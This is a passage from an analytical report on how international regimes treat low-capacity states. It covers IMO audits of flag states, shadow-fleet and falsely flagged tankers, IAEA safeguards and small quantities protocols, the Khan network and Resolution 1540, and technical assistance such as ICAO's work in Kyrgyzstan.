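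The audited state has considerable influence over the arrangements. It signs a memorandum of cooperation before the audit begins, and it must approve the members of the audit team, whom other governments nominate. The auditors interview officials, read documents and watch some of the work. They record a finding wherever the evidence shows a breach of a mandatory requirement. Under the procedures that IMO (2025) adopted for the next round of audits, the state must submit a corrective action plan within 90 days of receiving the interim report and carry it out within three years of the audit. IMO follows up three to four years after the audit, normally by checking documents.

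If the state does nothing, IMO can tell other members but cannot impose a penalty. IMO's procedures have no equivalent of ICAO's significant safety concern, so an auditor who finds that a state has stopped supervising its recognized organizations has no special channel for an urgent warning.

Outsiders learn much less from these audits than from ICAO's. The public can read a state's report only if that state agrees. IMO combines the results of several audits into an anonymous summary report, which shows governments the problems they have in common but doesn't help a port authority or insurer judge a particular flag. IMO has also published no scores by state, so nobody can compare audit results with accident records in shipping, as Spence did in aviation.

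### What the audits found

An IMO analysis of 68 audits counted 1,167 findings, or about 17 per state. In 44 of these findings, the state had no oversight programme for recognized organizations, which survey ships on its behalf. As many as 44 of the 68 audited states may therefore have delegated surveys without a proper system for checking the results, though the number is lower if any state had more than one such finding.

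The *III 12 Summary Report* (2026), by the French classification society Bureau Veritas, gives the main results of a newer analysis of 112 audits between 2016 and 2024. Delegation of authority was still among the five areas where problems recurred most. Failures to implement and enforce the conventions made up the largest share of shortcomings, and many states had never put treaty requirements into national law. Of the enforcement shortcomings, 52% came from having no enforcement measures at all, 17.4% from ineffective monitoring programmes and 14.2% from a lack of qualified and trained staff.

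Judging by these figures, a shortage of inspectors may be a fairly small part of the problem, but a lack of other staff may also help explain the 52%, because a state needs lawyers and officials to create enforcement measures. The analysis also counts audits rather than ships, so a failing in a state with ten ships has the same weight as one in Liberia.

The figures on root causes need even more caution, because the audited states named the causes themselves. The newer analysis sorts the causes into four groups. Gaps in resources accounted for a third of the causes in the management group, and missing national provisions for 54.5% of those in the legislation group. A government that neglected its ships for fear of losing fees is unlikely to write that down. It can blame a lack of money or trained staff instead, which is less embarrassing and may help it get technical assistance from IMO,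 which uses the audit results to decide where to direct its help (IMO, 2026). The figures therefore reflect what governments are willing to say they lack, and we cannot use them to determine how much of the failure is due to a lack of capacity and how much to a lack of will.

### The second round of audits

IMO completed its first round of audits in July 2026, covering 168 states, or 94% of its members. The second round starts in July 2027 and may take up to nine years. IMO audited about 16 states a year in the first round and will need to audit about 20 a year to reach every member in the second.

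States will have to keep information about their laws and procedures up to date on an online platform, and IMO will use that information to decide what to examine. Members will receive one another's audit reports and corrective action plans, and the public will see a chart of how fully each state implements the III Code. If the chart shows enough detail, it could make IMO's results as useful to outsiders as ICAO's.

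A state that seems to be doing well will qualify for a shorter audit. IMO will average three percentages:

- the share of the state's treaty obligations for which its own information indicates compliance
- the share of its questionnaire answers that indicate compliance
- the share of corrective actions from its last audit that it has completed

A state qualifies if its average is 70% or more. For example, a state that reports meeting 95% of its obligations and answers 95% of the questions satisfactorily would qualify even if it had completed only 20% of its corrective actions, because (95 + 95 + 20) ÷ 3 = 70%.

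The procedures limit the risk that a shorter audit misses a problem. IMO is supposed to verify the information the state provides, and auditors cannot skip a section of the III Code where the state still has an open finding. They always examine the general part, which covers the state's laws and the structure of its maritime authority. A shorter audit would be most likely to miss a problem that began after the last visit, in a section where the state wrongly reports no problems.

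The order of the audits is a bigger weakness. IMO will group states by the date of their first audit and take about two years over each group. Within a group, the states with the most unresolved findings go first, but a state in the last group has to wait no matter how many problems it has. Crew Mirror's *IMO Initiates Panama Audit to Assess Maritime Regulation Compliance* (2025) reported that Panama's audit was due in October 2025, almost ten years after the audits became compulsory. On this timetable, Panama, which has one of the world's largest registers, may not have its next audit until the mid-2030s.

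### Registers that take sanctioned tankers

A ship can change its flag in days, and the shadow fleet depends on this. The fleet consists of ships, many of them old and with hidden owners, that carry oil and other cargo for sanctioned countries outside the usual insurance and oversight. North Korea and Iran have used such ships for 15 to 20 years, and the fleet grew rapidly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted more than 2,100 ships in the fleet in early 2026, according to Riviera (2026), a shipping news publisher.

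When Panama, Liberia or Barbados removes a tanker, a smaller register often accepts it. RUSI lists Comoros, Cameroon, Gambia, Honduras, landlocked Mongolia, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Tanzania among these registers. Registers do not have to tell each other why they removed a ship. Thirteen registers, including the three largest, share this information voluntarily, but that does not help if the owner applies to a register outside the group.

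A flag state can sometimes register a sanctioned ship without breaching its duties. All UN members must apply UN sanctions, such as those on North Korea, but Gabon has no general duty to apply European or American sanctions on Russian oil. The law of the sea does require Gabon to make sure the tankers it registers are safe. Shadow fleet tankers are often old and poorly maintained, and some have worthless insurance. Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway, issued cover with no money behind it. If one of its customers had spilled oil, the coastal state would probably have had to pay for the clean-up.

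This makes it difficult to tell whether a state is unable to check ships or unwilling to. Some private operators of small registers have no staff or mandate to check owners against sanctions lists. Others probably consider it good business to register tankers that nobody else will accept.

Removing a ship from a register does not help the people on board either. LISCR (2026), the Virginia company that runs Liberia's register, reported on an April 2026 meeting of IMO's Legal Committee. The committee heard of 409 new cases of owners abandoning their crews in 2025, far more than in any earlier year. Many of the ships lacked the insurance meant to cover the crew's wages and journey home. Some registers had removed ships while the crews were still stranded, although a flag state keeps the responsibilities it acquired before the removal.

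### Flags used without the state's knowledge

Other ships fly the flag of a state that never registered them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo raised the problem at IMO in 2017, after finding about 73 ships fraudulently using its flag. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* records later cases involving Fiji, the Maldives, Micronesia, Nauru, Samoa, Tanzania and Vanuatu.

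In a typical case, people with no authority from the government set up what looks like a national ship registry, often with a website, and sell certificates. The ship then broadcasts an identification number containing the country's code, so tracking services show it under that flag. Anyone who checks only the papers and the signal may not notice the fraud. The deception fails if a port official or insurer contacts the real government and gets an answer. Some owners instead forge a certificate from a genuine registry.

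Once a government confirms that a ship is not on its register, IMO marks the ship as falsely flagged in its database. IMO recorded 529 such ships in the year to April 2026, and nearly 40 member states found that criminals had misused their flags. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) reports that African flags accounted for more than half the cases. Small island states and the least developed countries are frequent targets. These figures are minimums, because a ship is counted only after someone notices the false flag and the government confirms it.

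Of the 529 falsely flagged ships, 356 had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. About two-thirds therefore had neither a flag state nor a private surveyor responsible for their condition. The other 173 apparently still had a society, so some societies either had not noticed the false flag or had not acted on it.

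An owner who uses a false flag risks having the ship detained. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala*, which claimed to be registered in Djibouti. Djibouti had no record of it, so Estonia treated it as a ship without nationality, which cannot rely on the freedom of navigation that protects other ships. Owners probably take this risk mainly because genuine registers have refused or removed their ships. Windward found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags at the end of March 2026, and 88% had links to Western sanctions.

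Some ships may use a false flag only briefly. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 113 shadow fleet vessels that sailed under false flags between January and September 2025 and estimated that they carried 11 million tonnes of oil, worth $5.4 billion. That averages about 97,000 tonnes each, roughly one cargo for a medium-sized tanker.

The table compares a false flag with registration by a lax but genuine register.

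| | Lax genuine register | False flag |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the papers | The state or its contractor | Impostors or forgers |
| Does the ship have a nationality? | Yes | No |
| Who receives the fee | The state and its contractor | The impostors, if anyone |
| Can other states treat it as stateless at sea? | No | Yes |
| What the named state can do | Check the ship, or remove it | Deny the registration quickly and publicly |

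When a ship falsely claims a state's flag, the state is a victim. Better ship inspections would not have prevented the fraud, because the ship never goes through the state's procedures. For the same reason, the weak oversight, low fees and simplified procedures that The Maritime Executive blames for false flags better explain lax registers. To deal with a false flag, the government must be able to answer the telephone, search its own records and issue a denial, and a low-capacity state may find even that hard.

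Comoros, Gambia and Sierra Leone are on RUSI's list of registers that serve the shadow fleet, and ships have also used their flags falsely. A blacklist of flags would punish such a state both for ships it accepted and for ships it knew nothing about. An official has to check the individual ship to tell which has happened.

### What voluntary guidelines can do

In April 2026 IMO's Legal Committee approved voluntary guidelines on ship registration. They advise a register to verify a ship's identity and history, find out who really owns it, confirm that the previous register has deleted it, and check its classification and insurance. They also recommend closer supervision of recognized organizations and of private companies that run registers.

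The guidelines could help a register that wants to do well but doesn't know what to ask. They also give banks, insurers and port authorities a standard to hold a register to. A government can make the guidelines binding on a contractor by writing them into the contract.

They are much less likely to change a register that profits from not checking applicants, and impostors will ignore them. Members disagreed about how far a register should check owners against national sanctions, and LISCR reports that the committee recorded the differing views. Sanctions checks would lose registers in the shadow fleet trade more business than any other check. RUSI wants the Financial Action Task Force, the international watchdog for money laundering, to assess ship registers, because governments fear its public criticism.

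Liberia and a co-sponsor had proposed separate guidelines against fraudulent registries, and the committee plans to merge the two sets later. Liberia argued that the problem was "Flags of Non-Compliance" rather than open registries themselves. Liberia has an obvious interest in this view because it is the largest open registry, but the inspection records of the big open registries support the view.

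Governments did not accept even a modest duty to share information. At the July 2026 sub-committee meeting, they discussed requiring a flag state to notify IMO when it refused to register a ship that failed to meet international rules. The notice would have warned the next register the owner approached. According to IRClass, the sub-committee removed the requirement because members could not agree on its purpose or whether it would work.

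## How do nuclear safeguards treat states with little to inspect?

A state with hardly any inspectors can have thousands of ships on its register, but it can't acquire a nuclear industry as easily, because reactors need physicists, engineers and a regulator. States with a lot of nuclear material therefore usually have people who can account for it. A typical low-capacity state has very little, perhaps some uranium samples at a university and the depleted uranium that shields a hospital's radiotherapy machine. Regular inspections there would cost money and probably find nothing. In the 1970s the IAEA excused such states from most safeguards procedures, but thirty years later its Board decided that the exemption had gone too far.

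### From national accounts to inspections

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it accepts IAEA checks on all its nuclear material.

The agreement obliges the state to set up a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). In practice this means that a government office knows who holds uranium, plutonium or thorium, makes them keep records and collects the figures. The office sends the IAEA an initial report on all the country's nuclear material and design information for each nuclear facility. It then reports changes, such as imports and exports. From time to time, each facility measures its stock and compares it with the books:

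Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

A fuel factory that starts with 5,000 kg of uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,100 kg should have 5,100 kg left. If it measures 5,092 kg, then 8 kg is unaccounted for, and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. Its inspectors compare the factory's records with the state's reports and their own measurements, and check their seals and cameras for signs that anyone has moved material between visits.

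In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about 16 verifications per state, but countries with large nuclear industries need far more and many others need very few.

These checks can show that declared material is where it should be, but they are much worse at finding material that a state never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

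The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors responded in 1997 by approving a model additional protocol. A state that adopts the protocol must also tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, including undeclared ones, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also take swabs to look for traces of past nuclear work.

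### What the small quantities protocol suspends

The IAEA introduced a standard small quantities protocol in 1974. A state could have one if it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor or fuel factory, and if its total stock stayed below limits for each type of material.

The table compares the main limits with the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

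| Material | Limit for the protocol | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 1 kg | 25 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The exemption limits for materials that are close to usable in a weapon are a small fraction of a significant quantity. The limit for natural uranium is a full significant quantity, ten tonnes, which contains about 71 kg of uranium-235. A state would need an enrichment plant to separate the uranium-235, so the exemption was based on the assumption that a state with uranium but no facilities was far from being able to build a bomb.

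Under the original protocol, the state still had to use its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and have an accounting system. It also had to report imports and exports of nuclear material and tell the IAEA before it exceeded the limits. If it built a reactor, it had to tell the IAEA at least six months before putting nuclear material into it.

Most of the detailed procedures were suspended, however. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) identifies the two most important suspensions: the state did not have to send an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA had no right to carry out verification there.

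Under the original small quantities protocol, a state qualified for exemption because it had little nuclear material, but the protocol suspended both the report that would have listed the material and the inspections that could have checked the list. The IAEA therefore largely had to rely on the state's own claim that it qualified. ICAO also excuses small states from audit questions that do not apply to them, but its auditors examine the state first.

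In September 2005 the Board decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. The new version again requires an initial report and restores the IAEA's right to inspect. The state must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and a state that already has or plans one is not eligible for the protocol. Routine inspections remain suspended, so a state with a few kilograms of uranium still has little paperwork and few inspections.

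The Board could not apply the new text to existing protocols by itself, because each was an agreement with a government. So it authorised the IAEA's Director General to exchange letters with each state concerned. Two decades later, some states have still not agreed to the change.

### How many states remain outside full safeguards

Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan were the four states without nuclear weapons that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The IAEA counts three because it includes only parties to the NPT, which South Sudan had not joined.

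Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements into force. Somalia signed its agreement on 23 March 2026 and its additional protocol two days later, and both took effect on 10 April, according to the IAEA's legal office. ICAO has never managed to audit Somalia's aviation authority, which shows that joining a system is much easier than building an institution. The Board has also approved an agreement for Equatorial Guinea, but IAEA records from 2026 still did not list it as concluded.

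In mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements had no additional protocol in force. Small quantities protocols covered 99 states, just over half of those with comprehensive agreements. Of these, 86 had the revised text and 13 had the original, down from 15 at the end of 2024. Six states amended or cancelled their original protocols in the year to June 2025.

A state needs very little capacity to replace the original text, since it only has to exchange letters and the IAEA offers to help. The later duties take more work, because somebody has to find the country's nuclear material and write the initial report. A small government might put off the letters because nobody is responsible for the subject, because it knows it could not carry out the later duties, or because it prefers not to have inspectors.

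### Why the IAEA concludes less about some states

Each year the IAEA reports what it could conclude about every country where it applies safeguards. The conclusions for 2024, the latest year with a full breakdown on its website, depended largely on which agreements a state had.

| Group | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
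| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without additional protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Original small quantities protocol | 15 | Nothing |
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or properly left safeguards |
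| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |

The IAEA has drawn what it calls the broader conclusion for the 75 states in the top row. To do so, it must be satisfied that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA doesn't have enough information or access to judge that without an additional protocol. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna made the same point to the Board in June 2026, recalling the "lessons we learned in the early 1990s" (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026).

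Once a state has the protocol, the IAEA still has to compare its declarations with satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, and settle any inconsistencies. It first reached the broader conclusion for Morocco in 2024, although Morocco's protocol had been in force since 2011. For 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the IAEA again reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. It could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine, where wartime conditions outside Ukrainian control kept inspectors from some declared material.

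A narrower conclusion is therefore not an accusation, and neither is the lack of any conclusion for the 15 states with the original protocol, where the IAEA had neither the initial report nor the right to check. We can work out from the table that 14 of these 15 states also lacked an additional protocol. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 137 also had an additional protocol and 45 did not, and the third row accounts for 31 of those 45.

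The IAEA used to draw safeguards conclusions about states that still had the original text of the small quantities protocol, but stopped because so much time had passed since the text was revised in 2005. This puts some pressure on those states, depending on how much others care about the missing conclusion. A state with no plans for nuclear power loses little, but one that wants to buy a reactor may find suppliers uneasy about selling to it.

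The IAEA also adjusts its effort to how quickly a state could obtain material for a weapon. Its analysts list the possible routes, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. They class two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term. The IAEA checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had used its refined version of this method for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. Almost all of them could expect no more field visits than before.

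This is a sensible way to use a limited budget, and it generally puts low-capacity states at the bottom of the list. However, the analysis concerns the routes a state could take to make a weapon itself. A state with no short route of its own might still have factories that could supply somebody else's programme.

### An exemption that Saudi Arabia outgrew

Saudi Arabia signed the original small quantities protocol in June 2005, three months before the Board rejected that text. It qualified because it had almost no nuclear material, but it was not a low-capacity state in the ordinary sense, since it could easily have paid for a nuclear accounting office. The conditions depended on how much material a state had and took no account of what it could afford or might want later.

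Saudi Arabia then began building a small research reactor in Riyadh and announced that it wanted nuclear power stations. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said that the country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does. Under the original text, the government could have kept the reactor's design information from the IAEA until six months before loading fuel, and inspectors would have had no right to check the country's existing material.

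Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024 and now has an ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreement without an additional protocol. *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a November 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes a safeguards text that the United States and Saudi Arabia sent to the IAEA as part of a planned nuclear trade deal. The text would allow inspections with two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a site and 24 hours' notice otherwise. The additional protocol has the same notice periods, but the Saudi text applies them only to declared sites. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the outcome "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that an additional protocol provides more access. American lawmakers have yet to approve the deal.

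Under the original protocol, Saudi Arabia's exemption would have ended only when nuclear material was about to enter its reactor. The revised text ends the exemption when a state decides to build a reactor, which gives the IAEA years rather than months to prepare. The change also matters for poorer countries. Bolivia, which has been building a nuclear research centre with Russian help, cancelled its protocol in 2024 and that year joined COMPASS, the IAEA's training and support programme for national nuclear accounting systems.

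### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia by way of Dubai

Small quantities protocols deal with states that may have undeclared nuclear material, but the best-known case of weak states helping to spread nuclear weapons technology involved factories and traders that had no nuclear material.

In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led the enrichment work behind its nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology abroad, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya.

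Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant, which requires thousands of precisely made centrifuges. Khan's associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, ordered aluminium components from Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company. The Malaysian police later concluded that the company believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Traders in Dubai received the goods and sent them on, so the Malaysian export papers did not mention Libya. In October 2003 the German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* on its way from Dubai to Libya and found containers of centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

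Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates was trying to obtain nuclear weapons, and neither was especially poor. The network could place orders in Malaysia because it had good engineers. But the two countries lacked both effective laws to control such exports and officials trained to recognise them. In the terms used for shipping and aviation, they were low-capacity in one area of regulation and quite capable in most others. The network could move its business to them, and the harm reached other states.

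The network also bought from countries that had export controls. Firms in Turkey supplied electrical parts, a company in South Africa built pipework for the centrifuge plant, and Swiss and German engineers worked for Khan. Weak controls in Malaysia and Dubai made the network's work easier, but strong controls elsewhere did not stop it. We know only about the suppliers that investigators found, so we can't calculate how much harder Khan's work would have been if every country had had good laws.

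Safeguards inspectors had little chance of noticing the Malaysian order. A centrifuge casing contains no uranium, so it never enters a state's nuclear material accounts. An additional protocol, which requires states to report exports of certain enrichment equipment, would have helped somewhat. But a government can report only what it knows about, and the Malaysian authorities did not know that a precision engineering company was making centrifuge parts.

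### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, and it deals with private actors such as smugglers and terrorists. It requires each state to do three things:

- give no support to private actors trying to obtain these weapons
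- pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors to make, acquire, transport or use them
- control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks, and rules on exports and on goods passing through its ports.

The third duty would have covered both the Malaysian factory and the Dubai traders. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution bound every member state immediately, without ratification. Under safeguards, by contrast, each state must sign an agreement and can keep an outdated protocol for decades.

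The Council could require a state to have export controls but could not supply customs officers to enforce them. The resolution recognises that some states may need help and invites others to provide it. A committee of the Council collects national reports, records each state's laws and enforcement measures in a standard table, and passes on requests for help. It doesn't inspect or punish states.

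States were supposed to report by October 2004. When the committee reviewed progress in 2016, 17 had never done so. By its next full review, in 2022, more than 180 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once. The Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032 that year.

These figures are weak evidence of enforcement. A report may list a law that no customs officer knows how to apply, much as several African states score well on aviation law and badly on resolving safety issues. The committee relies mainly on what governments tell it and on official public sources. It does not publish a score for each state, so we cannot compare scores with known smuggling cases the way Spence compared audit scores with fatal accidents.

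The two countries at the centre of the Khan case both passed export control laws, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia, with its Strategic Trade Act, in 2010. American pressure and the embarrassment of the case probably mattered as well as Resolution 1540. The Emirates went much further after deciding to build nuclear power stations. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that in 2025 the country received the broader conclusion for the fourth year in a row. It had the money to hire regulators and, once it wanted reactors, a strong reason to satisfy foreign suppliers.

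### Were the known violators low-capacity states?

The IAEA's Board has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements.

| State | Finding | What the state had done |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Ran a secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon |
| Romania | 1992 | Secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in the 1980s |
| North Korea | 1993 | Refused access to sites that could have shown how much plutonium it had made |
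| Libya | 2004 | Imported uranium and centrifuges without declaring them |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Hid enrichment work for many years, and later failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites |
| Syria | 2011 | Built an undeclared reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 |

All six states had nuclear scientists and at least one declared research reactor. They broke their agreements because their governments chose to hide nuclear work, not because they lacked people to fill in the forms. Libya comes closest to a low-capacity state, since it had to buy a centrifuge plant that its own engineers could not have designed, and many of the centrifuges were still in boxes when it gave them up. But Libya did not need that technical capacity to comply with its agreement.

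Iran shows how far a capable state can resist safeguards. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for nuclear material at three undeclared locations, which the agency linked to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In 2025 the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material, including highly enriched uranium, at several Iranian facilities, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA now monitors it mainly by satellite.

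Capable states also make smaller breaches. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium without reporting it. The Board expressed concern but did not find the country non-compliant. Low-capacity states are more likely to send reports late or leave things out of them. In a 2026 statement to the Board, Japan mentioned such delays and omissions but did not name the states responsible.

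Two of the six cases come close to separating the effects of capacity and will, because the government changed while the country's nuclear expertise stayed much the same or declined. Romania's new leaders asked the IAEA to investigate what Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had done. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government blocked the IAEA's inquiry for years, until that government fell in December 2024 after a long civil war that had badly damaged the state. The transitional government had fewer resources than Assad had in 2011, but it cooperated. Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the new government announced a discovery of nuclear material. *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, reports that the IAEA removed Syria's non-compliance from its agenda the next month, after 15 years.

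No state with a small quantities protocol in operation appears on the list of violators. This fits the view that states with little to inspect are a low risk, and the IAEA is probably right to spend most of its time on other states. But their absence from the list is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original protocol took away inspectors' right to check for violations.

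## Does technical help bring weak states up to standard?

A government that wants to carry out a safety rule cannot do so without trained inspectors. ICAO, IMO and the IAEA therefore offer technical cooperation, such as training, expert advice, equipment or money, to help states meet standards. The managerial school sees this as the natural answer to much non-compliance. It suits states that want to comply but lack the means. Training is of little use to a ship register that earns fees by asking shipowners no questions.

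The three agencies organise their help in similar ways.

| | ICAO | IMO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The state agrees a plan with ICAO, often after a bad audit | The state files a request, or IMO plans a programme around needs that many states share | The state applies for a support programme or asks for an advisory mission |
| Who pays | Donor states, industry, a voluntary safety fund and ICAO's regular budget | IMO's own fund, trust funds, and agreements with governments and other donors | Mainly voluntary contributions from member states |
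| What the state gets | Visiting experts, training on the job, better handbooks | Workshops, legal advice, online courses, places at maritime universities | Reviews, training, software, equipment, legal advice |
| How long it lasts | Two to three years for a country plan | Days for a workshop, several years for a larger project | Three years for a full programme |

A government must request this help or at least agree to it. In July 2025 the IMO opened an online request system to all its members, and any state with a safeguards agreement can apply for the IAEA's main support programme, according to the agency's *COMPASS*. A government is more likely to use help it has chosen, but a ministry with nobody to write the application may never get any.

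### Kyrgyzstan's two safety concerns

ICAO launched its No Country Left Behind campaign in 2014 to direct help to states that struggle to apply its standards. It advertises Kyrgyzstan as one of the campaign's successes. A 2016 audit had found two significant safety concerns there, one in personnel licensing and one in aircraft operations.

The work began in February 2017 and ended in May 2019, after Kyrgyzstan resolved both concerns. ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* reports 11 missions to the country, which took 71 working days of ICAO's regional staff time. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, and training schools in France, Britain and Singapore offered free places on their courses. Fifteen Kyrgyz inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training. The government changed its aviation law, gave the authority more money and let it recruit more inspectors.

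The project seems to have taken little effort, although the 71 days exclude the lent experts and consultants, the free courses, and separate help from the European Union and the airline industry. The country's score also rose only modestly. ICAO reports that effective implementation rose about seven points, from 65.28% to 72.41%, but describes this in one place as the state's score and in another as its score for licensing and operations. States that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024 gained about five points on average, and many of them had no such project.

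The help removed the two urgent problems but did not bring the whole system up to the standard European regulators wanted. The EU had banned every Kyrgyz airline in October 2006, after its experts found that the aviation authority could not enforce safety standards and that most of the airlines they inspected had their main place of business in another country. Foreign operators were using Kyrgyz certificates, which made Kyrgyzstan a weak link of the kind familiar from shipping.

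The ban lasted until June 2026, seven years after ICAO's project ended. The reform that preceded its removal was much harsher than training. The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026) reports that the authority reassessed every certified airline under a revised aviation code between December 2025 and February 2026, and that the number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight. An EU team then visited two of the remaining airlines and checked how the authority applied the new rules.

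Some of the 13 airlines may hardly have been flying, and the new requirements were stricter than the old ones, so we cannot conclude that all 13 had been unsafe since 2019. But after more than two years of ICAO help, the authority still had 21 certified operators, and when it re-examined them all, it could vouch for only eight. The EU also found that some weaknesses remained, including inconsistent refresher training and document control. By the time the EU's safety committee met in May, Kyrgyzstan had dealt with 19 of the team's 23 observations.

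An ICAO team visited Kyrgyzstan again from 30 September to 7 October 2026. The Kyrgyz authority announced that the team had raised no critical issues (K-News, *Кыргызстан успешно прошел проверку ИКАО*, 2026), but it did not give a new score.

Kyrgyzstan received advice, spent more of its own money and wanted its airlines readmitted to Europe, all at the same time, so we cannot tell from this one country how much each contributed. But the order of events suggests that training the inspectors was easier than taking certificates away from companies, which needed a government with a strong reason to do it.

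ICAO has since made this kind of help more systematic. In 2024 it agreed its first Country Strategic Plan of Action, a three-year programme with Uzbekistan described in Uniting Aviation's *The partnerships, commitment and priorities that are advancing aviation safety in Uzbekistan*.

### Where the money for shipping goes

IMO spent $23.7 million on technical cooperation in 2025. Split equally among its 176 member states that year, this would be about $135,000 each, perhaps enough to pay for a few specialists but not for a maritime authority.

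Donors decide what much of the money is for. The Nautical Institute's *Global Maritime Capacity Building* (2026), a report by the professional body for ships' officers, lists the 2025 pledges to IMO's long-term projects in four areas:

- climate: $6,300,000
- security: $5,252,941
- gender programmes: $2,300,000
- maritime safety: $297,442

Safety received about 2% of these pledges. IMO can still spend money from its own fund on safety, so safety's share of all its work will be higher. Even so, few donors are offering to fund the help a state needs to supervise the companies that survey its ships. According to IMO's *Integrated Technical Cooperation Programme (ITCP)*, the organization's income sources include trust funds that donors set up for specific issues. Donors probably find spending on climate easier to defend at home than spending on a foreign flag registry.

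IMO's *Capacity-Development Strategy* (2025), which governments adopted that December, is meant to match help more closely to need. It replaced a strategy meant to last until 2030. Each country's needs should be assessed before any activity there, and IMO should use the state's audit findings and corrective action plan to choose courses and projects. The strategy also calls for larger projects that run for several years.

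IMO has been slow to use audit results to plan assistance. Its audits became compulsory in 2016, but IMO's *Report of the Technical Cooperation Committee on Its Seventy-Fifth Session* shows that in June 2025 governments were still asking the staff to find better ways to do this. They also asked for regular assessments of whether the help was reducing the problems that auditors kept finding. The 2025 strategy leaves the performance indicators to a later implementation plan.

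According to the committee's report, IMO has trained 1,866 people from 165 member states and associate members since 2006, or about 11 per state, in 88 workshops and courses connected with its audits. Governments have nominated few of them as auditors. The others may still use the training at home, for example to prepare their country for its own audit, but IMO cannot tell from attendance figures whether they do.

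### The IAEA's advisory missions and COMPASS

The IAEA's help with safeguards mostly concerns the national systems that account for nuclear material. One form is an advisory mission by IAEA staff and outside experts, which a state must request.

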